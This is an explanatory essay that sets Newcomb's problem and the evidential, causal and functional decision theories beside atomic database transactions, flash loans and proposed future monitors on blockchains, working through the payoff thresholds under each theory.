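# Atomic transactions and Newcomb's problem

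## What are Newcomb's problem, the three decision theories and an atomic transaction?

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow from its choice. A person's winnings seem to depend on a decision that the person has not yet made. Philosophers have argued over the problem since 1969. An atomic transaction, which programmers use routinely, is a group of actions of which either all or none take effect. Whether an early action in the group takes effect can therefore depend on a later one.

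### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. In the version usually used today, a person faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and keeps whatever is inside.

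Earlier, a predictor studied the person and forecast the choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing and left the box empty if it was two-boxing. The person knows all of this and knows that the predictor is usually right, but does not know the forecast.

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
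| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column of the table, taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more than taking one, so the person gains by taking the extra box whatever the predictor did. Decision theorists say that an option dominates another if it does better in every possible state, so two-boxing dominates one-boxing. But if the person takes one box, the predictor very probably foresaw it, and the million is there. If the person takes both, the predictor very probably foresaw that too, and the person gets only $1,000. On this reasoning, one-boxing looks far better.

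Readers have split over the two arguments from the start. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Martin Gardner handed his *Scientific American* column to Nozick, who sorted the first 148 letters from readers trying to resolve the puzzle. Eighty-nine favoured one box, 37 favoured both, five proposed some form of cheating, and 17 thought the set-up impossible or inconsistent. Nozick also corrected the many one-boxers who mistook the dominance argument for an attempt to outwit the predictor. Its defenders expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think it best to take both boxes. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, finds no consensus after fifty-seven years of debate.

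Neal also sets out conditions that most discussions leave unstated, several of which affect the arithmetic below. The probability that the predictor is right, called its accuracy R, is the same whichever choice the person makes. The person cares only about the money, values each extra dollar equally, and plays once, so building a reputation with the predictor is pointless.

### Correlation without influence

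Newcomb's problem is hard because the choice correlates with the contents of the opaque box but doesn't causally influence them. People who take only that box mostly find it full, and people who take both mostly find it empty. But the predictor finished with the box before the choice, and nobody can alter it afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the problem's essential feature as an inferior act that correlates with a good state without causally promoting it.

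Newcomb's problem is difficult only if the choice doesn't affect what is in the box and the forecast is better than chance. If the choice caused the box to be filled, one-boxing would be like paying $1,000 for a million. If the forecast were no better than a coin toss, nobody would have a reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

The first half can fail if the person thinks about the choice before the predictor has set up the boxes, because that thinking might affect the forecast. Neal therefore requires that the person have ample time to think afterwards. The second half can fail too. Suppose the predictor asked a contestant only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can then work out that the opaque box is empty before she has decided anything. She learns nothing more about the contents from her choice, and in Neal's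 view she no longer faces Newcomb's problem.

When two things correlate and neither causes the other, they usually share a cause. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) draws Newcomb's problem as a diagram in which arrows stand for causes. No arrow runs from the act to the forecast, since the forecast came first, and none runs from the forecast to the act, since the person never learns what the forecast was. Both have earlier causes, namely traits of the person that the predictor can observe and the way the person makes decisions.

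Nozick used an example to show that this kind of correlation need not be a reason to act. A man knows that his father was either S or T. S had a gene that disposes its carriers to scholarship and also causes a disease, which killed him in his thirties. T did not have the gene. The man somewhat prefers graduate school to a career in professional baseball. Nozick thought it would be "perfectly wild" for him to choose baseball because choosing scholarship would suggest that S was his father. The choice may change the man's estimate of who his father was, but it cannot change the fact. Nozick was careful about how much this proves. Anyone who uses a clear case to settle a difficult one must explain why the difficult one is less clear, and most people find Newcomb's problem less clear than this example.

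### Three ways to calculate

Under evidential, causal and functional decision theory (EDT, CDT and FDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. In the formulas below, *a* is an act, *s* is a possible state of the world (here, the opaque box is either full or empty), u(a, s) is the payoff from *a* in *s*, and Σ means the sum over all states.

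**Evidential decision theory** directs the agent to choose the act that has the highest expected value given that the agent performs it:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

The expression P(s | a) is an ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the state given the act. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, sum up the rule as choosing the action with the best "news value". For someone who one-boxes, the box is full with probability R. For someone who two-boxes, it is full with probability 1 − R. Hence:

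V(one box) = R × $1,000,000

V(both boxes) = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

The first exceeds the second when 2,000,000 × R is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when R exceeds 0.5005.

| Accuracy R | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

EDT therefore recommends one-boxing even if the predictor is barely better than chance. The threshold is this low because the opaque box may hold a thousand times as much as the transparent one. Neal points out that R would have to exceed 0.55 if the ratio were ten to one. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes at an accuracy of 0.6. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do, and the table shows that EDT, at least, recommends one-boxing by a wide margin at that accuracy.

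A conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero, so an agent already certain of taking both boxes cannot use the formula to evaluate taking one. The verdict therefore depends on the agent giving each act a nonzero probability.

**Causal decision theory** directs the agent to choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value:

U(a) = Σ P(s | do(a)) × u(a, s)

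The notation "do(a)" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means imagining that the act is set to *a* from outside, letting the change affect whatever the act causes, and keeping everything else fixed. Older versions of causal decision theory use different methods. In a 1972 letter, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed using the probability that a state would hold if the agent performed the act. David Lewis averaged over hypotheses about what causally depends on what. All three versions agree in Newcomb's problem.

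The act does not cause the contents of the box, so the probability that the box is full is the same under both acts. Call it p:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever the value of p. The predictor's accuracy does not change this difference, but it can affect how much the agent expects to earn. For example, an agent who follows CDT, knows it, and faces a predictor with R = 0.99 should put p at about 0.01. The agent then expects about $11,000 from taking both boxes and $10,000 from taking one.

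**Functional decision theory** is much younger. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, direct the agent to choose the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results wherever that procedure is at work or somebody predicts it. In the same notation:

F(a) = Σ P(s | do(my procedure outputs a)) × u(a, s)

Under FDT, the agent imagines a change one step further back, in the procedure that produces the act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if the sum were different, it would be different on both, and someone who reads one display can be fairly sure what the other shows. A good predictor likewise has a working model of the agent's procedure. When the agent imagines the procedure's output changing from two-boxing to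 one-boxing, it must also imagine the forecast changing to match, apart from the predictor's errors. At R = 0.99, the values are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both, so FDT recommends one-boxing.

These are EDT's figures, but the two theories reach them differently, which leads to different recommendations in cases like that of the two fathers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. On the standard reading of EDT, the agent should refrain because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking. A lesion does not model anyone's reasoning, so changing the output of the agent's decision procedure would not change whether the agent has the lesion.

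FDT's weak point is that nobody has an accepted method for discovering what would follow if a fixed procedure gave an output that it does not give. Yudkowsky and Soares list this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. By contrast, Pearl and others have worked out how to discover causal structure by observation and experiment. MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as a relative of CDT that selects a decision rule instead of a single act and counts logical dependence as a kind of causation.

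The three theories agree on most everyday decisions. For example, students who study for an exam are more likely to pass because studying helps them pass, so the conditional and causal probabilities match. The theories disagree only when something correlates with the act for a reason other than the act's effects.

One-boxers often point out that they tend to leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand. Causal decision theorists usually reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a two-boxer makes the best of a poor situation. Sjölander makes the dispute measurable by imagining an official who could make a whole population follow one theory, for example through schooling. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing forecast if the population follows CDT instead of EDT. Provided that everyone's beliefs are correct and that EDT does lead people to take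 one box, the CDT population earns more on average only if Δ is smaller than the small prize divided by the large one, which here is 0.001. If the predictor looks only at age, sex and education, and would miss the effects of the schooling, Δ is zero and the CDT population earns $1,000 more per person. If the predictor can detect how people decide, Δ is close to one and the CDT population earns far less. The result therefore depends largely on what the predictor tracks, which cannot be determined from its accuracy alone.

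### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a second case, the act that seems to matter also comes last. An agent is dying in a desert when a driver offers a ride to the city, on condition that the agent withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce payment once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying in the desert would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once safely in the city, should the agent pay?

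The figures come from Yudkowsky and Soares. In Parfit's original version (1984), a motorist's car breaks down at midnight, and he promises a stranger "a great reward" for a lift home, but he cannot lie convincingly. Because he always avoids doing what would be worse for himself, he knows that he would not pay, and so he spends the night in the desert. Later writers raised the stakes to life and death and set a price, which is only $100 in the version quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*.

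The hitchhiker differs from the person with the boxes by already knowing, when deciding whether to pay, that the ride took place. EDT therefore recommends not paying, as CDT does, because refusing is no longer evidence that the ride didn't happen. FDT still recommends paying.

### The bank transfer

Suppose Alice has $500 in her account and sends $100 to Bob. The bank's software must subtract $100 from Alice's balance and then add $100 to Bob's. If the machine fails between the two steps, the $100 has left Alice's account but hasn't reached Bob's.

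An atomic transaction prevents this. IBM's *Properties of transactions* uses a transfer of this kind as its example and states that if the system cannot complete both parts, neither may happen. If the credit to Bob goes through, the transaction commits, meaning that both changes become final together. If the credit fails, the system rolls the transaction back, cancelling the debit and restoring Alice's $500. The manual for the database system PostgreSQL adds that a program totalling the balances of all the bank's branches while the transfer is under way must not count the debit from Alice's branch without the credit to Bob's.

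Just after the software subtracts the $100, Alice's balance inside the transaction is $400. Whether that balance will ever count, and so whether she has paid, depends on a credit that the software has not yet attempted. The person in front of the boxes seems to be in a similar position. The predictor has already acted, but whether the person has won a million seems to depend on a choice they have not yet made. The hitchhiker's ride also seems to depend on a payment that can only come after it.

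In both Newcomb's problem and an atomic transaction, something earlier appears to depend on something later. The question is whether the dependence is the same in both. This comparison appears in neither the decision theorists' work nor the database manuals, so the answer has to come from the definitions.

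## How can a later action decide whether an earlier one takes effect?

A later action can determine whether an earlier one takes effect if the computer performs the earlier one provisionally and holds back its effects until the later one succeeds or fails. Databases do this for bank transfers. Since 2020, lenders on the Ethereum blockchain have used the same method to lend large sums to strangers without collateral.

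### A database transaction from start to finish

Suppose again that Alice has $500 and sends $100 to Bob, who has $200. The bank's program opens a transaction with the command BEGIN, which groups everything the program does next. It then ends the group with either COMMIT or ROLLBACK, according to a database course at Aalto University.

| Step | Balances inside the transaction | Balances everyone else sees |
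|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Alice $500, Bob $200 | Alice $500, Bob $200 |
| Subtract $100 from Alice | Alice $400, Bob $200 | Alice $500, Bob $200 |
| Add $100 to Bob | Alice $400, Bob $300 | Alice $500, Bob $200 |
| Either COMMIT | Alice $400, Bob $300 | Alice $400, Bob $300 |
| Or ROLLBACK | Alice $500, Bob $200 | Alice $500, Bob $200 |

The two columns differ in the middle rows because the database keeps more than one version of each balance. According to training material from Postgres Pro, a PostgreSQL transaction that changes a row works on its own version while other transactions read theirs. The $400 is actually stored, as Alice's balance in the transaction's provisional state, meaning what holds inside the transaction before it commits or rolls back.

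The machine could lose power at any point, so the database also keeps a log. Under the central rule in PostgreSQL's *Write-Ahead Logging (WAL)*, the system writes a description of each change to permanent storage before it alters the files that hold the data. After a crash, the database reads the log and repeats any change that had not reached those files. If the log contains no record that the transaction committed, the database treats the transfer as cancelled.

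The program can also test a condition late in the transaction. Suppose Alice tries to send Bob $600. The program subtracts the money from her balance, which provisionally falls to −$100, adds $600 to Bob's, and only then checks whether hers is negative. PostgreSQL's tutorial gives a negative balance as the reason for issuing ROLLBACK instead of COMMIT. The program can safely debit first and check afterwards because no other transaction works with the −$100.

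Committing is a small, separate step after all of these. PostgreSQL records that the transaction has committed, without rewriting the new balances, and from then on other transactions read the new versions of the rows. After a roll-back, the rejected versions can stay on the disk for a while, but other transactions skip them because the transaction that wrote them never committed.

### Keeping outsiders away from provisional changes

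Suppose Bob could see his provisional balance of $300 and withdrew it all in cash just before the transfer failed. Rolling back the transfer would cancel the database entries and return his balance to $200, but it could not recover the $300 in cash that the bank had already paid out.

Programmers call the protection against this "isolation". Reading another transaction's uncommitted changes is a "dirty read". According to PostgreSQL's *Transaction Isolation*, the database prevents dirty reads at every isolation setting, although the SQL standard permits them at the weakest one. A transaction can still read its own uncommitted changes. If a second transaction tries to change Alice's balance in the meantime, it has to wait until the first commits or rolls back.

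At the strictest setting, a program should also not treat data it has read as valid until its own transaction has committed, because the database may still find a conflict with another transaction and cancel this one. PostgreSQL's documentation advises programmers to retry the transaction then and not to rely on what the cancelled attempt read.

Isolation makes a roll-back complete. If outsiders could act on a provisional change, cancelling it would not undo their actions. A single database can isolate changes to its own records, but transactions across several systems need further arrangements.

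### A flash loan, call by call

A blockchain is a database of transactions that many computers share and update together. On Ethereum, each transaction is atomic and can set off a long series of operations by smart contracts. These are programs on the blockchain that hold assets and move them by fixed rules. The sender pays the network a fee, called gas, for the computation.

A flash loan is a loan without collateral that the system rolls back unless the borrower repays it within the same transaction. The developers of a service called Marble came up with the idea in 2018. *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets* (Mandin, 2025) dates the first flash loan to January 17, 2020, when somebody borrowed $33.10. Mandin counts about 10 million flash loans in 2024, worth more than $2 trillion, on Ethereum and ten compatible blockchains.

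The borrower needs a smart contract too, since no human could act quickly enough. Ethereum's standard for flash loans, ERC-3156, prescribes the order of events:

1. The borrower sends a transaction that calls the lender's function `flashLoan` and names the amount and the contract that will receive it.
2. The lender's contract transfers the money to the borrower's contract.
3. Still in the middle of `flashLoan`, the lender's contract calls a function named `onFlashLoan` in the borrower's contract.
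4. The borrower's code runs. It can trade with the money in any way it likes, and before it finishes it must give the lender permission to collect the loan plus the fee.
5. Control returns to `flashLoan`, which tries to collect. If it succeeds, the function finishes normally. If it fails, the lender's contract reverts the transaction, which is Ethereum's term for rolling it back.

The borrower's code therefore runs inside a function of the lender's that has not yet finished, so the lender's code runs last, however the borrower's code ends. Lenders check for repayment in different ways. In the common pattern that Trail of Bits' *How Sui Move rethinks flash loan security* (2025) describes, the lender's contract records its balance before the transfer, checks it again after the borrower's code has run, and reverts if the balance has fallen.

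The borrower cannot keep the money by sending it to another account during step 4, because that transfer belongs to the same transaction and would roll back with everything else. An outsider cannot use the money before the check either, because Ethereum processes transactions one at a time. *Flash Loans* (Qureshi, 2020) compares this to "freezing time" while a transaction runs. An exchange that takes part in the transaction does trade other assets for the borrowed money, but if the loan fails, the trade also rolls back and the exchange recovers those assets.

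Sui, another blockchain, does not use the balance check. Its lending function issues a receipt with the money, and the programming language prevents anyone from storing, copying or discarding that receipt. Only the repayment function can destroy it. As Trail of Bits explains, a transaction is invalid if the receipt still exists when it ends, so a borrower cannot complete the loan without including the repayment.

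### One million dollars, repaid and not repaid

Suppose a borrower notices that a token is slightly cheaper on one exchange than on another, and takes a flash loan of $1,000,000 to profit from the difference. The lending service Aave charged a 0.05% fee when it launched the current version of its flash loans, which would be $500 on this loan. Suppose also that the trade brings in $2,000 and executing the transaction costs $20, whether or not it commits.

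The execution cost is an assumption, because real costs vary widely. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports flash loans that used more than 4 million units of gas, compared with 21,000 for a simple payment.

In the first run, the borrower's code gives the lender permission to collect. In the second, it makes the same trade but withholds permission.

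| Step | Run with repayment | Run without repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Lender transfers the loan | Borrower holds $1,000,000 | Borrower holds $1,000,000 |
| Borrower's code trades | Borrower holds $1,002,000 | Borrower holds $1,002,000 |
| Borrower's code decides on permission | Grants it | Withholds it |
| Lender tries to collect $1,000,500 | Succeeds, leaving $1,500 | Fails |
| Result | Transaction commits | Transaction rolls back, leaving $0 |
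| Execution fee | −$20 | −$20 |
| Borrower's overall result | **+$1,480** | **−$20** |

For a moment in the second run, the borrower's contract provisionally holds $1,002,000 and has not agreed to return any of it. The contract can keep any of this money after the transaction only if it lets the lender collect $1,000,500.

A borrower may also want to repay but be unable to. If the trade brings in only $300, the contract holds $1,000,300, which is $200 less than the repayment due. Unless the contract has other money to cover the difference, the transaction rolls back and the borrower again loses $20. With these figures, the trade must bring in more than $520 for the borrower to profit. Qin and colleagues describe a real case from July 31, 2020, in which a trader borrowed about $2.05 million in one dollar-backed token, exchanged it for another and back again, repaid the loan and made $16,182.

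Barring software faults, the lender is safe in both runs. It ends with either its million and a $500 fee or just its million, so it can lend to a stranger without asking for collateral or checking the borrower's character. The lender doesn't need to predict whether the borrower will repay, because the loan takes effect only if the borrower repays.

### What survives a roll-back

A roll-back restores the balances, but not everything else. The clearest exception is the $20 in the example. In *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi*, Saggers, Alemu and Mnohoghitnei note that the gas fee is non-refundable, while the lender's commission is due only if the transaction succeeds. They found that a flash loan used about fifteen times as much gas as a standard transaction, so a failed attempt isn't always cheap.

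A failed attempt usually leaves a public record too. As Mandin explains, the network ordinarily includes the attempt in a block and marks it as failed, and the only balances that change are those involved in paying for the gas. DSHR's Blog (2023) reasonably objects that "reversed" is not quite the right word for a transaction that still costs its sender gas. But it also says that the failed transaction never becomes part of the blockchain's history, which is wrong for ordinary transactions. If traders send their transactions through a service called Flashbots, however, failed attempts stay off the blockchain and the traders pay no fee for them.

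Databases can also keep some effects of a transaction that rolls back. A shop's database might use a counter to number its orders. If a transaction takes number 1043 and then rolls back, PostgreSQL does not return the number to the counter, so the next order gets 1044 and 1043 stays missing. Changes to such counters are also visible to other transactions immediately, so counters are an exception to isolation as well as atomicity.

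A flash loan has no duration by the blockchain's own clock, which is why Qureshi argues that lenders cannot charge interest on it in the usual sense, but time still passes while computers perform its steps one after another. By the time the borrower tries again, somebody else may have taken the profitable trade. Anyone who watched the failed attempt may also have learned something from it, including how the borrower's code behaves when it has the money, so a roll-back might be used to forecast a choice.

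### Waiting for transactions that have not happened yet

A flash loan has to finish within one transaction, so the borrower cannot invest the money today and repay it tomorrow. In *Monitoring the Future of Smart Contracts*, Capretto, Ceresa and Sánchez (2024) propose relaxing this limit with a mechanism they call a future monitor. It would let a transaction stay undecided for a while, then commit or fail depending on what happens in later transactions.

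A contract that takes part in a transaction can mark it as undecided. The contract can then change that mark to "commit" or "fail" within a fixed window, which Capretto and colleagues measure as a number of later transactions. If several contracts are monitoring the transaction, a single "fail" cancels it. If a contract is still undecided when the window closes, a timeout rule that its programmer wrote in advance determines whether the mark becomes "commit" or "fail", so no transaction stays undecided indefinitely.

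Meanwhile, the balances are unsettled, so the blockchain's record splits into two branches, one in which the undecided transaction commits and one in which it fails. The system carries out each later transaction in both branches. If a later transaction is undecided too, each branch splits again. With a window of two transactions the resulting tree can contain seven states, and with a window of ten it can contain 2,047. Capretto and colleagues expect most transactions not to use monitors, which would keep the tree much smaller. They also prove that once the first window has filled, each new transaction makes exactly one older transaction permanent, so only one path through the tree survives.

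The proposal builds on optimistic rollups, existing systems that process transactions away from the main blockchain. These systems delay the final result so that others can challenge mistakes, and at the time of the proposal the delay was a week. Future monitors would use the same delay.

With this mechanism, a lender could offer what Capretto and colleagues call an atomic loan. The borrower receives the money in one transaction, invests it in a second, and repays it in a third. The lender's contract marks the first transaction as undecided and changes the mark to "commit" when the repayment arrives. Its timeout rule is "fail", so if the borrower does not repay in time, the surviving branch is the one in which the loan failed and the lender still has its money.

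The borrower has to be careful, however, because its instructions run in both branches. Capretto and colleagues imagine a borrower with 100 tokens. Suppose it borrows 50 and its investment breaks even. In the branch where the loan commits, the borrower's balance rises to 150 and returns to 100 after repayment. In the branch where the loan fails, the borrower never receives the 50 tokens, but a carelessly written contract pays the lender 50 anyway, leaving the borrower with 50.

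This does no harm if the lender is honest, because the repayment causes the loan to commit and the bad branch disappears. But a dishonest lender could accept the repayment and never change the mark. The timeout rule would then cancel the loan, the bad branch would survive, and the lender would end with 1,050 tokens after lending nothing. To prevent this, Capretto and colleagues propose that the borrower's contract record each loan when the money arrives and repay only what the record shows. The branch where the loan fails has no such record, so the contract does not pay.

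A database protects outsiders by hiding provisional changes from them. Future monitors instead let other people's transactions build on provisional changes, so the system has to work out those transactions for each possible outcome.

### In what sense does the earlier step depend on the later one?

Popular accounts of flash loans often sound as if the future were changing the past. The security company OpenZeppelin (2020) called a flash loan "a Schrödinger loan" and said that whether the funds are lent depends on a future event. The online tutorial *Flash Loans: The Physics of Atomic Credit* says it will analyse the "time travel" property of roll-backs, and describes the universe resetting itself when a borrower fails to repay. Even Saggers and colleagues, who are more careful, write that such a borrower never receives the loan. BloombergQuint's *Flash Loans Are Providing Instant Cash to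 Crypto Speculators* says that, as far as the blockchain is concerned, the lender had the funds all along.

The last two descriptions fairly describe the final balances, but not what the computers did. In both runs of the $1,000,000 example, the lender's contract transferred the money and the borrower's code traded with it. The runs are identical until the borrower's code grants or withholds permission. If withholding permission had changed the past, the second run would contain no transfer, and the borrower would have had nothing to trade with.

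Every cause comes before its effect. The provisional transfer makes the trade possible, and the trade provides the money for the repayment. The repayment satisfies the lender's check, so the transaction commits. The repayment doesn't affect the transfer itself, which has already happened, but it does affect whether the transfer becomes final, which is still undecided when the borrower's code chooses whether to repay.

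The puzzle comes from an ambiguity in the phrase "the lender made a loan". It can mean that the lender's contract transferred the money, which is true in both runs and can't be changed by anything later. Or it can mean that the loan took effect, which requires both the transfer and the commit, so the statement is partly about a later moment. Similarly, a bet placed on Monday becomes the winning bet when a horse comes in first on Saturday. The race determines how we can describe Monday's bet, but it changes nothing that happened on Monday.

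Future monitors follow the same order over a longer interval. The system computes both branches forward in time, and a later transaction determines which one it keeps.

Whether the earlier steps of an atomic transaction take effect depends on the later steps, because the later steps cause the commit. In Newcomb's problem, no commit remains when the player chooses, so the choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box.

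## What do the three theories advise inside an atomic transaction?

Causal, evidential and functional decision theory (CDT, EDT and FDT) disagree about Newcomb's problem. But all three recommend taking one box in a version where the player chooses before the commit, provided that the system cancels more than one breach in a thousand.

### Newcomb's problem with a commit

Suppose a smart contract takes the predictor's place. It opens a transaction by provisionally putting $1,000,000 into the opaque box. The transparent box holds $1,000 as usual, but that money is outside the transaction, so a roll-back doesn't affect it. The contract then checks whether the player takes one box or both. If the player leaves the $1,000 behind, the transaction commits and the player keeps the million. If the player takes both boxes, the contract rolls the transaction back, the million returns to its owner, and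 the player leaves with $1,000.

Checks can fail, so let e, the enforcement probability, be the probability that the contract does cancel a breach. Correct code on a working blockchain would put e very close to 1. A lower value could stand for a software fault, or for a contract that depends on an unreliable report of what the player took. The expected payoffs are:

One box: $1,000,000

Both boxes: e × $1,000 + (1 − e) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − e × $1,000,000

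One-boxing is better when e exceeds 0.001.

| Enforcement probability e | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| 0.001 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $991,000 |
| 0.5 | $1,000,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $11,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

This game is an example constructed for comparison, not a case from the literature. It drops one of Neal's conditions, that nobody can change the contents of the boxes once the predictor has filled them. By Neal's standard it is therefore not a Newcomb problem, but it shows how much depends on that condition.

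The three theories give the same threshold through different reasoning. Under EDT, the probability that the million stays is 1 given one-boxing and 1 − e given two-boxing. Under CDT, the player imagines that somebody sets the choice from outside. The contract would check a forced choice exactly as it checks a free one, so the probabilities are the same. Under FDT, the player imagines a different output from their decision procedure. This would change the choice that the contract checks, so the probabilities are again the same.

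The theories agree here because the choice is correlated with the million only through the check, which the choice causes to pass or fail. They could disagree if something else linked the choice to the check. Suppose some players can read the contract's code and take both boxes only when they find a fault in it. Most two-boxers will then have kept the million, even if 99% of contracts are sound. A player who can't read the code should not expect the same result, and EDT gives that player the right advice only if the player takes into account being unable to read it. The figures above are based on the assumption that the choice reveals nothing about whether the check works.

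The dominance argument for two-boxing also needs another look. Whether the million stays or goes, a player with both boxes has $1,000 more than a player with one, just as in Newcomb's problem. But here the choice affects whether the million stays, and a dominance argument is sound only if the choice has no influence on the states it compares. In David Lewis's version of CDT, as Huttegger (2023) describes it in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the states are hypotheses about what causes what, which no act can alter. In this game the relevant hypotheses are that the check works and that it doesn't:

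| | Check works (probability e) | Check fails (probability 1 − e) |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither row is better in both columns, so neither option dominates, and a causal decision theorist has to weigh the probabilities like everyone else.

### Why one threshold is 0.001 and the other 0.5005

In Newcomb's problem, EDT and FDT recommend one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy R exceeds 0.5005. This is equivalent to the 0.001 threshold, even though the number is much larger. One-boxing gives up a sure $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000, so it pays if it raises that chance by more than 0.001.

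In the atomic version, the chance of ending with the million is 1 for a one-boxer and 1 − e for a two-boxer, a difference of e. In Newcomb's problem, the chances are R and 1 − R, a difference of 2R − 1, which exceeds 0.001 when R exceeds 0.5005. The formulas differ because a useless check has e = 0, while a predictor that guesses at random has R = 0.5.

CDT uses only the threshold for e. Under CDT, taking only one box in Newcomb's problem doesn't raise the chance of getting the million, so no predictor is accurate enough to justify it.

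A small change makes the payouts in the two games match exactly. Real transactions sometimes fail even when everyone follows the rules, for instance when a database finds that two of them conflict. Suppose the contract wrongly withdraws the million from 1% of one-boxers and rightly withdraws it from 99% of two-boxers. One box is then worth $990,000 on average and both boxes $11,000, which are EDT's figures for Newcomb's problem at R = 0.99. Someone who saw only the players' choices and payouts could not tell which game they had played. Yet CDT recommends one box in the atomic game and both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

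### Where the arrows run

The games differ in what causes what. In Newcomb's problem, two chains of causes lead from the player's way of deciding to the payout:

- way of deciding → choice → payout
- way of deciding → forecast → contents of the opaque box → payout

In the atomic version, the second chain starts from the choice itself:

- way of deciding → choice → payout
- choice → commit check → final contents of the opaque box → payout

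To apply CDT, the player imagines setting the choice from outside, which cuts the causal arrows into the choice and keeps those leading out. In Newcomb's problem, the choice and the forecast are connected only through the player's way of deciding, which influences both, so the cut removes the connection. In the atomic version, the connection survives because it runs forward from the choice through the commit check.

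EDT cuts no links, so both connections count. FDT changes the way of deciding, which comes one step before the choice, and the contents of the box depend on the way of deciding in both games.

An experiment could reveal the difference. MacDermott and colleagues explain that one could estimate the probabilities CDT needs by randomly assigning acts to similar agents and recording the results. The assignments would have to come from outside, so that a predictor could not have foreseen them.

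Suppose 1,000 players would all take one box if left alone. In Newcomb's problem with R = 0.99, the predictor fills about 990 of their boxes. An experimenter then tosses a coin for each player and orders about half of them to take both. About 99% of the boxes in each group are full, so the players with both boxes average $991,000 and the others $990,000. In the matching atomic game, the contract checks what each player actually took, whether or not the experimenter ordered it. The players with both boxes average $11,000 and the others $990,000.

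### Three links between a choice and a million

To distinguish kinds of dependence, Yudkowsky and Soares extend their example of two distant calculators working out the same sum. One calculator is in Paris, where a scribe watches it and writes down its result. Its output causes what the scribe writes, but not what the second calculator displays. The Paris calculator is also pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. If somebody had bought a green one for Paris, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

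Yudkowsky and Soares say that the scribe's note and the second calculator's display "subjunctively depend" on the sum, and they treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. The colour in Tokyo doesn't depend on the colour in Paris, either causally or subjunctively. FDT takes account of everything that subjunctively depends on the agent's decision procedure, and CDT only of what the act causes.

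A commit check is like the scribe because it responds to what the player did, a link that can be called causal enforcement. A predictor with a good model of the player is like the second calculator because the predictor and the player share a decision procedure. A choice can also correlate with a good outcome only because some earlier condition produces both. Such a common cause is no more responsive to the agent's reasoning than the colour of a calculator in Tokyo is.

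The usual example of a common cause is a lesion that produces both a love of smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares trace this case, called the smoking lesion, to the philosopher Brian Skyrms in 1980. In their version, 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without it. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000, and doesn't know whether they have the lesion.

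Allan Gibbard and William Harper noticed in 1978 that EDT's calculation for Newcomb's problem carries over to this case with a change of labels. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, then:

V(refrain) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

V(smoke) = $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000

The two figures are the same as before, so EDT recommends refraining. CDT and FDT both recommend smoking, because the lesion does not depend on the agent's decision under either theory.

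| Link | Example | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal enforcement | Atomic version, e above 0.001 | One box | One box | One box |
| Shared decision procedure | Newcomb's problem, R above 0.5005 | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Common cause | Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain, on the standard reading | Smoke |

When the figures are matched at $990,000 and $11,000, EDT gives the same advice in all three cases. CDT's advice differs only in the atomic version, and FDT's differs only in the lesion case.

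Causal decision theorists often say that one-boxing is as irrational as refraining from smoking to avoid having the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by imagining two offers to a CDT agent. The first, taking effect before the predictor makes the forecast, would bind the agent to take only one box. The second, taking effect before the cancer spreads, would bind the agent not to smoke. The agent would accept the first because it makes a full box more likely, and refuse the second because it does not improve the odds of survival. So even by CDT's own standards, the predictor and the lesion differ in a way that matters to some decisions. This does not prove that the difference should matter once the boxes are filled, which is what CDT and FDT disagree about.

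### How secure are these verdicts?

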